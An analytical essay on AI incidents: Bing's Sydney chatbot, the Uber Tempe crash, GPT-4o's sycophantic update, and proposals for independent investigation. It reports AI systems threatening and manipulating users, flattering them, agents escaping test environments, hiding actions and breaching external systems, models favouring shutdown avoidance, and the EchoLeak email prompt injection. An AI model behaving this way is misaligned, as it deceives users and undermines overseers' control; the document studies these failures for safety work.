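# What AI incidents show about developers' care and competitive pressure, and what they show about technical difficulty

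## Two things an AI failure can reveal

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts against its developer's intent in a way that could have caused harm. People who worry about more powerful systems study incidents for signs of what might happen later. The same incident can offer lessons about both how hard it is to make AI systems behave as their developers want and how carefully companies test and release them. In February 2023, a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing, set off an early public argument about which lesson to draw.

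### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft announced the chatbot in the same week that Google and the Chinese company Baidu announced theirs, Bard and Ernie Bot. Microsoft's partner OpenAI, which had released its own chatbot, ChatGPT, about ten weeks earlier, supplied the large language model that Microsoft's chatbot ran on. A large language model is a program that learns to continue whatever text it receives. Microsoft first gave access to a limited group of users, and many of them soon began posting their conversations online.

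Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, collected some of the most striking replies from Bing Chat in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. When a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot argued that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and wrote, "You have not been a good user." The chatbot, code-named Sydney, told another user who had published its internal rules, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Hubinger could not be certain that every example was real, but he included only those with screenshots. Mowshowitz added conversations with journalists in *AI #1*, a roundup of that week's events. In one, the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. In another, it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler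 and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

Some of these users had tried to provoke the chatbot. The New York Times reporter asked it to describe its "shadow self", which more or less invites a dark answer. But the person who wanted cinema times had not tried to provoke it, and a commenter under Hubinger's post got a suspicious, defensive reply to a harmless question about ASCII art.

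Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend" (Fortune, 2023). By then Microsoft had limited users to five messages in a conversation and fifty in a day. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was disingenuous to call the problem one of tone, and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed guardrails that ChatGPT had. Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in November 2023 and has long since replaced the model behind it.

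### The trials in India

Microsoft had some warning. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude new chat mode in Bing. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted from the thread, in which the chatbot wrote "You are either ignorant or stubborn" and refused to accept any feedback. Fortune names the user as Gupta and traces the rudeness to a comparison with a robot named Sofia. The Microsoft representative who handled the complaint seemed not to know what Gupta was talking about.

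The thread became widely known only after the launch. Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, put it at the end of a timeline that began with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after about 16 hours of racist output. When Futurism's *Beta Busted* covered the discovery, a Microsoft spokesperson replied that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature the company had been testing earlier.

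Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, described the trials differently. In posts reproduced in the thread under Hubinger's post, he said that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He said the hostility surprised his team because they had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual responsible-AI issues. Gupta's complaint shows that the claim of zero feedback cannot be literally true, but it may be an honest report of what reached the team if support staff did not understand the complaint and did not pass it on. It is also unclear which model Gupta was using, because Parakhin described a series of versions that began with a Microsoft model and ended with OpenAI's best.

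A later Windows Central article relays a Wall Street Journal account that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, before OpenAI released it, without proper approval from the safety board the two companies shared. The lack of approval makes the trials look worse, but it doesn't show that they turned up anything alarming.

### The guess about missing training

ChatGPT rarely behaved like this, which made Bing's behavior puzzling. A raw language model will continue insulting text as readily as polite text, so developers train it further before they offer it as an assistant. OpenAI first trained ChatGPT's model on sample conversations in which people wrote both sides. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark the model's answers as good or bad and the training makes answers like the good ones more likely. Politeness and a steady character come largely from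 this second stage.

In a long comment on Hubinger's post, the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on sample dialogues instead. He noted that the chatbot repeated itself the way raw models do. He also argued that Microsoft had probably received a bare model without ChatGPT's training data or code, because Microsoft and OpenAI shared as little as they could. In his view, the less than two and a half months since ChatGPT's success was too short a time to rebuild the data and code and fit them into a search engine. Gwern found some support in a talk by Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft, since her description of the training did not seem to mention anything like RLHF.

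Gwern later added that his guess had been confirmed, citing among other evidence a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft in early 2023 against rushing to integrate its technology "without training it more". The report supports the claims that the model needed more work and that Microsoft had been told so. It does not specify which stage was missing, and on that point "confirmed" is Gwern's own interpretation.

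Microsoft had taken some safety precautions. Bird described a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to study the new model. The chatbot also had a filter for obviously violent or harmful text, which probably explains why several users saw threatening messages appear and then vanish. These measures addressed the dangers Microsoft had in mind, which do not seem to have included a chatbot that started arguments with its users.

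### "Yes and no"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had been writing about the possibility of advanced AI systems developing aims of their own and overpowering humanity. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he asked whether Bing was a first sign of this and answered "yes and no".

On the "no" side, he thought the chatbot was probably acting out a kind of story from its training text, and he doubted that it had developed many goals of its own in training. He found Gwern's guess plausible, in which case the fault "could be straightforward to fix". The chatbot also posed no threat of catastrophe. On the "yes" side, he pointed out that companies were racing to build ever larger systems with very little idea of how they worked inside. If market conditions didn't change, companies could also rush far more powerful systems to customers.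 He expected Microsoft to get the chatbot under control and warned that its success might give false reassurance.

Karnofsky's "yes" was about a little more than corporate haste. He was most disturbed that nobody outside the companies could say why the chatbot behaved as it did. This was partly because Microsoft and OpenAI were secretive and had published little about the training, and partly because of the state of the science, which would have limited a patient company too.

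The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours came to a similar view and separated the questions more sharply. Its post *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* suggests that Microsoft may have released the chatbot early because of internal pressure to ship before Google, poor communication with OpenAI, or technical requirements peculiar to a search engine. It adds that if Microsoft used RLHF at all, it probably used too little data, poor data or a worse version of the method. None of these would be a deep obstacle. The feared kind of failure requires a system that has goals and plans towards them, because such a system would have reason to preserve itself and seek power whatever its goals were. The post found little sign that Bing was such a system.

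On this view, the case did show that companies may release systems before they are ready in order to win a race. The author did not extend this conclusion to dangerous systems. Bing's faults looked to him like those of buggy software, and he guessed that companies would have stronger reasons to be careful as the potential harm grew. He worried about one exception, in which a company builds a dangerous system without realising it.

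The evidence for a race was reasonably good. Fortune (2023) reported in launch week that Microsoft had been working on the project since the previous summer, but that excitement over ChatGPT had brought "new urgency". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", meaning Google. It is harder to establish whether the hurry kept Microsoft from doing the training it needed, because a company can also misjudge its product when it has no rival.

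### The terms, and four combinations

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Bing's chatbot failed by that definition, since Microsoft almost certainly didn't want it to threaten customers. 80,000 Hours reserved the term "misalignment" for systems that aim at the wrong thing, so its author denied that Bing was an example. A commenter under Hubinger's post similarly objected that a model can output a sentence about killing someone without having a plan to kill. Hubinger answered that he had chosen his examples by a simpler test, which was whether the model did what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. The two sides meant different things by "misalignment", and the cause of the failure remained an open question under either definition.

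Technical difficulty is how hard alignment is for a competent developer who takes the time needed. Without the conditions of competence and time, any botched product would count as proof that alignment is hard. Developer practice is how a developer tests and monitors its systems, decides on release and acts on warnings. Race pressure is the incentive to cut time or care because a rival may reach the same goal first. It can cause bad practice, but so can inexperience, poor communication and misjudgement.

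Alignment may be easy or hard, and a developer may or may not take the care it requires. Each of the four combinations has its own pattern of failures.

| | Adequate developer | Inadequate developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy problem** | Serious failures are rare, and repairs last | Failures occur that known methods would have prevented |
| **Hard problem** | Failures occur in spite of careful work | Failures occur, and more care would have prevented only some of them |

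Suppose that Gwern was right and Microsoft released a model without the training that makes chatbots polite. Such a model will insult people whether alignment is easy or hard, because nobody has done even the easy work. The insults are about equally likely in either case, so they give an observer no reason to change an opinion about how hard alignment is. But they are much less likely from a developer who does the full training and tests the result in long conversations, so they do give a reason to think worse of Microsoft's practice. An observer can calculate how much to change each opinion with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

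What outsiders should conclude depends largely on whether they know about the omission. When the conversations first spread, they knew only that the chatbot was hostile, so it was reasonable to take both explanations more seriously than before. Gwern's later guess about the omission removed most of the reason to think the problem was harder, to the extent that they believed it.

The Bing case also does not show that alignment is easy. The evidence that training might have prevented Bing's behavior came from ChatGPT, which had received that training and mostly stayed civil. That success was limited to manners in a 2022 chatbot. When a developer's practice is poor, nobody finds out what careful work would have achieved, so the failure leaves open how hard alignment is.

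One commenter defended Microsoft's practice, pointing out that a limited release to a small group exists to find faults of this kind before everyone gets the product. This defence has some force, but it is weaker because Gupta's complaint and OpenAI's reported warning came first.

### Hubinger's worry about larger models

Hubinger was mainly surprised by how poor the fine-tuning (the further training of the raw model) appeared to be in the conversations, which is a point about Microsoft's practice. He also raised what he called "the scary hypothesis", that threats and manipulation of this sort may be harder to train out of larger and more capable models. Microsoft had said that its model was more powerful than ChatGPT's, so it might have made a fair attempt and failed. Bing would then be an early sign of a technical difficulty that gets worse as the industry advances.

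He had some grounds for this. He had co-authored *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a study from the AI company Anthropic that put large numbers of test questions to models of different sizes. Larger models gave more answers that favoured gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and in some cases so did models with more RLHF. One commenter on his post noted that the result held for models playing the part of an assistant and might not hold for other uses; Gwern replied that Sydney was meant to be an assistant. Another saw a mismatch, because the same study had found that large models were sycophantic, tending to repeat a user's opinions, whereas Sydney fought with its users. Gwern thought the sycophancy was too weak to settle the question, since before any RLHF the largest model echoed the user about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

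The more damaging reply concerned Sydney's training. Hubinger's hypothesis is about what survives a proper attempt at removal, and if Microsoft never applied RLHF, it made no such attempt. One reader immediately concluded that, on Gwern's account, Sydney was no evidence that OpenAI's method fails on larger models. Gwern agreed, but thought ChatGPT did show the method's weakness. It behaved better than Sydney and had been through the full training, yet users were already tricking it into breaking its rules.

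About a year and a half later, Gwern reported that personas resembling Sydney had appeared in other companies' models as well as in Microsoft's Copilot. He suspected that the newer models had learned the character from the many Bing conversations and articles in their training text. That would make it a different problem from the one Hubinger described, because it would depend on the training text and would not necessarily get worse as models get larger.

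## Reconstructing what the developer knew and did

Much of the argument over Bing's chatbot concerned facts that outsiders did not have. They could not be sure which stage of training Microsoft had left out, or whether anyone on the Bing team had read Gupta's complaint. Before judging a developer's practice, an observer has to work out what the developer knew, when it knew it and how it responded.

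### The order of the work

The first step is to establish dates, because a complaint or a failed test counts against a developer only if it came before the decision it should have changed. After a public failure, people also tend to remember the early signs as clearer than they were. Gupta's complaint matters because it came more than two months before Microsoft's launch.

The observer next lists the checks that the developer's own policies called for, such as tests, reviews and approvals, and then finds out which ones the developer ran, who did the work and how long each took. Duration matters because a policy document can use the same name for a one-day test and a two-month test. If a known safeguard was available and nobody used it, the developer skipped a check.

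The observer then looks for who saw a warning and who made the decision. A manager who releases a product despite a tester's report has overruled a warning. If a complaint never gets beyond the support desk, the fault is different, although customers may suffer the same harm.

The last step is to note what the developer changed after the incident and how long the change took. If the repair took a few days with existing tools, the developer could probably have made it earlier. That inference is weaker if the developer needed the incident to learn what to repair.

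### The Tempe crash

Few investigators have answered these questions about an automated system as fully as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, which investigators took from the car's own data:

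| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software classed her as an unknown object and assumed that she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | It classed her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | It classed her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
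| 1.5 | 44 | It classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | It classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she would go because each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

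When the software did detect the emergency, Uber's limits on braking kept it from doing much. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. If a crash was unavoidable within these limits, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

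The operator was looking down at her phone. Her streaming account played a television show throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been attending to the driving system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use. The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

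Besides the immature software and the distracted employee, the Board looked at the safeguards that Uber had removed. The Volvo had come from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency brakes that could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two engineering reasons: their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

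In the autumn of 2017, Uber also removed the second employee who had ridden in the car to record unusual events. It gave that job to the driver, with a tablet to make it simpler, and described the change as an operational decision that let it increase the number of test cars. The Board's account of the change doesn't name the manager who made it.

The cameras inside the cars could have made up for some of this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's reviews caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The company dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest, so it knew about the problem before the crash. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Uber also knew about jaywalkers, since its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for them, but its software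 made no provision for jaywalkers.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The Board also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. Investigators were told that the state's agencies had sought no safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

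Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later. By then its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on how to rank braking commands, so Volvo's safeguards could stay on. They had also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep each object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. Uber had put the second employee back in the car, set up a safety department and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away.

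None of these repairs seems to have needed a scientific advance, which makes it harder to blame the crash on the limits of the technology at the time. But they took months, and Uber tested the new system only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased, but that result applies only to those conditions, not to a 45 mph road. The Board accepted that identifying objects is hard for any automated car, but said Uber should have expected such mistakes and kept other layers of protection to catch them.

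### What each kind of source can prove

The crash record is unusually strong because the Board compiled it. The Board has a mandate from Congress and investigates to establish facts, not to assign blame. US law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. Fortune (2019) reported that the Board published more than 400 pages of supporting documents two weeks before it was due to meet to decide on a cause. Outsiders could therefore check the evidence themselves.

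An independent investigation like this is the best source on a developer's decisions, but most AI incidents never get one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, the outsiders who examined the breach had OpenAI's consent. Such investigators can do honest work, but the company has some control over what they see.

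A company's own post-mortem ranks next. The company has the logs and can question its staff, so it is usually the best source on what a system did. It also chooses what to publish, so an admission that damages the company is more credible than a reassurance. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. That is a reasonable hypothesis about the model, but to judge OpenAI's practice, a reader would also need to know who tested the combination, what they reported and who approved the release.

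A post-mortem can be accurate and still mislead if it explains how the machine failed but omits the developer's decisions. If Uber had published only what happened in the last six seconds before the crash, most readers would have concluded that recognising pedestrians at night is a hard problem, and they would not have learned about the missing second employee, the unwatched recordings or Volvo's disabled emergency braking.

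Court filings need more caution, because each side writes them to win. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. In Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025), his father alleges that the company put speed and market share ahead of young people's safety. That remains an allegation until a court tests it. Litigation can also uncover facts that no one else was looking for. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set home care hours for people with disabilities. Its errors affected more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. Recipients complained about drastic cuts, but the state agency and the vendor found the errors only after a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

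Staff who talk to the press are sometimes the only people who will say who objected to a decision, but they may have a grievance or know only one part of the company. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark includes no number, date or description, so it proves very little. It is more useful as a lead, and Blumenthal followed it up by asking OpenAI to list and describe every such incident.

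Incident databases are the least useful source for reconstructing what a developer knew and did. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann warns that, because it depends on journalism, the database overrepresents events that attract attention. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor, also built from news articles. The summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is labelled "AI generated". It names OpenAI and Anthropic and describes what their agents did, but not who designed or approved the tests. Entries like this help researchers find cases and notice similarities between them.

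### Frameworks for tracing causes

Once the facts are in order, an investigator still has to sort them into causes. Hoffmann's study, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, offers six mechanisms of harm. She drew them from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three involve intent:

- harm by design, where the developer builds a system to do harm;
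- misuse, where a user turns a system to harmful ends;
- attacks on the AI system itself.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and bias;
- failures of human oversight;
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it.

Several mechanisms can operate at once. The Tempe crash was both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight.

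The category of oversight failures includes checks that took place but were worthless. One of Hoffmann's examples is a voice-recognition system that a testing company used to catch cheating in an English exam for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings, which should have made anyone suspicious of it, yet the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result.

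Hoffmann's scheme is less useful for understanding a developer's earlier decisions. She traces the "chain of harm" from a system's deployment to the injury, so a test that the developer skipped before release falls outside it. She concludes that an AI failure means either that existing safety practices are not yet effective enough or that developers and deployers have not implemented them properly. An incident in the "AI failure" category may therefore reflect either technical difficulty or poor practice.

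Ezell and his co-authors start from aviation, where accident investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to sort causes into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are unsafe acts such as a pilot's error, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. In Tempe, the unsafe act was watching a television show at the wheel. The preconditions included working alone with a machine that rarely required intervention. Supervision failed when nobody reviewed the recordings. At the organisational level, the company had no safety department.

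Ezell and colleagues propose three groups of causes for incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and the code that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request or hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people do.

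To tell the causes apart, investigators need the agent's full activity logs, records of every change to the system and details of the tools it used. The paper illustrates this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Some evidence is also kept only briefly, if at all. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it kept none.

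The framework explains an agent's behaviour better than a company's. Its system factors include the results of design choices, but have no obvious place for a manager's decision to shorten a test or dismiss a complaint. An investigator who wants to judge the developer should keep aviation's two upper levels, supervision and organisation, alongside the three new groups.

### METR's proposal

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has proposed a way to get the missing evidence. The proposal is dated 28 July 2026 on METR's *Updates* page, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent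 researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. To find the root causes, investigators would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause.

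Investigators would need a lot of access to reconstruct what a developer knew and did. They would need to run the models themselves to try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data with automated classifiers to see how often similar incidents had occurred in training. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

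Most of these questions concern the model's tendencies, so the proposal is especially useful for learning about technical difficulty. Staff interviews and the question about active safeguards could also reveal a developer's decisions, if investigators ask about them. But METR, unlike a public agency, cannot compel answers, and legal duties to report serious incidents are only beginning to appear.

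METR's earlier work also shows how much a count of public failures can miss. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report. A database built from news articles cannot count incidents that companies don't disclose, so a developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds may appear more careless than one that doesn't search.

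Even an accurate count of earlier incidents doesn't show how many were warnings the developer ignored, so each case has to be read individually. IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents before Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that another vehicle had hit Uber's car in 33 of them, and that a passing pedestrian had vandalised the car in two more.

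## Testing whether a missing check would have prevented the failure

No developer runs every possible test, so after almost any incident a critic can find one that the developer left out. The omission matters only if the missing check would probably have changed the outcome. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash examined whether the emergency brakes, which had been disabled, would have done so. Outsiders can seldom rerun an AI incident that way, so they have to reason from dates, costs and what happened afterwards.

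### Four findings

| Finding | What happened | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | The developer did not use a known, available test or safeguard | Developer practice |
| Overruled warning | A check signalled trouble and the developer set the signal aside | Developer practice |
| Missing method | No known check would have found the fault, or no known technique would have fixed it | Technical difficulty |
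| Blind spot | The fault passed the checks in use, although the developer could have built a better one | Either, depending on what the better check would have cost |

Uber skipped a check when it drove its cars without Volvo's automatic emergency braking. If OpenAI told Microsoft that Bing's model needed more training, Microsoft overruled a warning. Overruling a warning tends to reflect worse on a developer than skipping a check, because someone had already found the problem. But it can be defensible, since many warnings are false.

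It is harder to establish that a method was missing, because the observer has to show that nobody knew how to prevent the failure. In early 2023, for example, people could trick ChatGPT into breaking its own rules. OpenAI knew about such tricks and could test for them, but no training technique of the time reliably stopped them.

Some blind spots are much harder to fix than others. If a fault gets through because every test conversation stopped after five messages, the developer could correct that in a day, so the gap reflects on its practice. If the fault could only have been found by reading a model's aims from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably, the blind spot is almost the same as a missing method and counts as evidence of technical difficulty.

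### The questions to ask

Four questions help an observer to choose among the findings:

- Did the check exist at the time?
- Would it have caught this particular fault?
- What would it have cost?
- Did the fault stay away once the developer added the check?

A check counts as having existed if someone had published or used it before the release and the developer could have run it with the tools it had. A test that researchers invented in response to the incident doesn't count, though it may show that a better check was feasible.

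The best way to test whether the check would have caught the fault is to run it on the version that failed and the version before it, and see whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. Usually only the developer can do this, because companies rarely let outsiders use a model they have withdrawn. The check would have prevented the failure only if someone had also been willing to act on the result, and a manager who had just dismissed one warning might well have dismissed another.

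The cost includes staff time, computing, delay and the good releases that false alarms would hold up. American courts have a rule of thumb for such cases, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a dispute over a barge that had broken loose. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. For a test before release, the rule becomes

*C* < *p* × *d* × *L*

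where *C* is the cost of the test, *p* the probability that the fault is present, *d* the chance that the test finds it and the developer acts, and *L* the loss avoided. The value of *p* has to be the one that a sensible person would have given before the release. If one release in ten has a serious fault and the test catches eight faults in ten, *p* × *d* is 0.08. The test is then worth running whenever the loss would be more than 12.5 times its cost.

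The last question helps separate a fault that nobody looked for from one that nobody can fix. If an ordinary repair lasts, that suggests the developer could have fixed the fault earlier, while a fault that keeps coming back despite honest effort is harder to fix than it looked. This evidence can mislead, because a developer changes many things between versions and may train its next model to score well on the new test.

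### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Employees came to call this version HH. Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly. One user proposed, as a joke, to open a cafe that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. It also encouraged people who were angry or about to do something rash. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

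OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared a week after the release and is unusually detailed. OpenAI had trained HH by reinforcement learning on scores from several sources, which it calls reward signals. One of these signals was new and came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

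Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, after the rollback, OpenAI's teams concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Before the release, OpenAI tested HH with automated tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automated results looked good. In the A/B test, people preferred HH's answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

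The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just used to train HH. If that training had taught HH to win approval by flattery, the A/B test would have counted the approval as an improvement and missed the problem.

### The testers' warning

Only the hands-on testers had doubts. OpenAI says in its post-mortem that some of them felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, which fits the definition of an overruled warning. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

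The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test report. But if the team had already identified sycophancy, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than its own account describes.

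It remains unclear who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not attribute the decision to him or anyone else. They write only that "performance metrics won out over vibes". The Decoder's later article *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relies on their report for this point, claims that management overrode the team because engagement came first. That may be true, but it goes further than their report. A reader can conclude that the company overruled its testers, but not which manager did it or what that person had read.

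Commentators also disagreed about how bad the decision was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a note on OpenAI's post of the same name, thought the biggest mistake was to favour automated tests and A/B results over the opinions of people who had used the model. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, was more forgiving in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to look at before a release, nearly all of them favourable. Researchers learn to trust measurements over impressions, and new models often feel odd for reasons that nobody can pin down. He rejected the theory that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, and called the flattery a training and evaluation error.

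### The test that OpenAI did not have

Apart from the testers' complaint, nothing in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, included avoiding sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not turned that work into a release test.

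Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured the behaviour in several companies' assistants and traced part of it to the human ratings used in their training. All else equal, the ratings somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, though they also favoured truthful ones. So both the fault and a likely cause were publicly known by 2025.

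This makes the missing test look like a skipped check, and some AI experts told the Times that they were astounded OpenAI did not have one. But the existing tests may not have caught HH. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) explain in *FIGS* that early evaluations mostly checked whether a model changed a correct answer when the user disagreed with it. HH's most obvious faults were extravagant praise and encouragement. A model could keep giving correct answers to arithmetic questions when challenged and still tell a user that a terrible business plan was brilliant. No one has published the result of running the older tests on HH, so it is safer to attribute the failure to a blind spot in testing than to a skipped check.

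A test for sycophancy would probably have been easy to add. HH's fault was large enough for ordinary users to notice at once and for staff to sense beforehand, so the test would not have needed much precision. OpenAI was already working on such tests, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the incident persuaded the company to speed up the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, describes a working test in which the company gave each model realistic conversations and scored its answers for sycophancy. OpenAI had this test in place a little over three months after the incident, apparently without any scientific advance.

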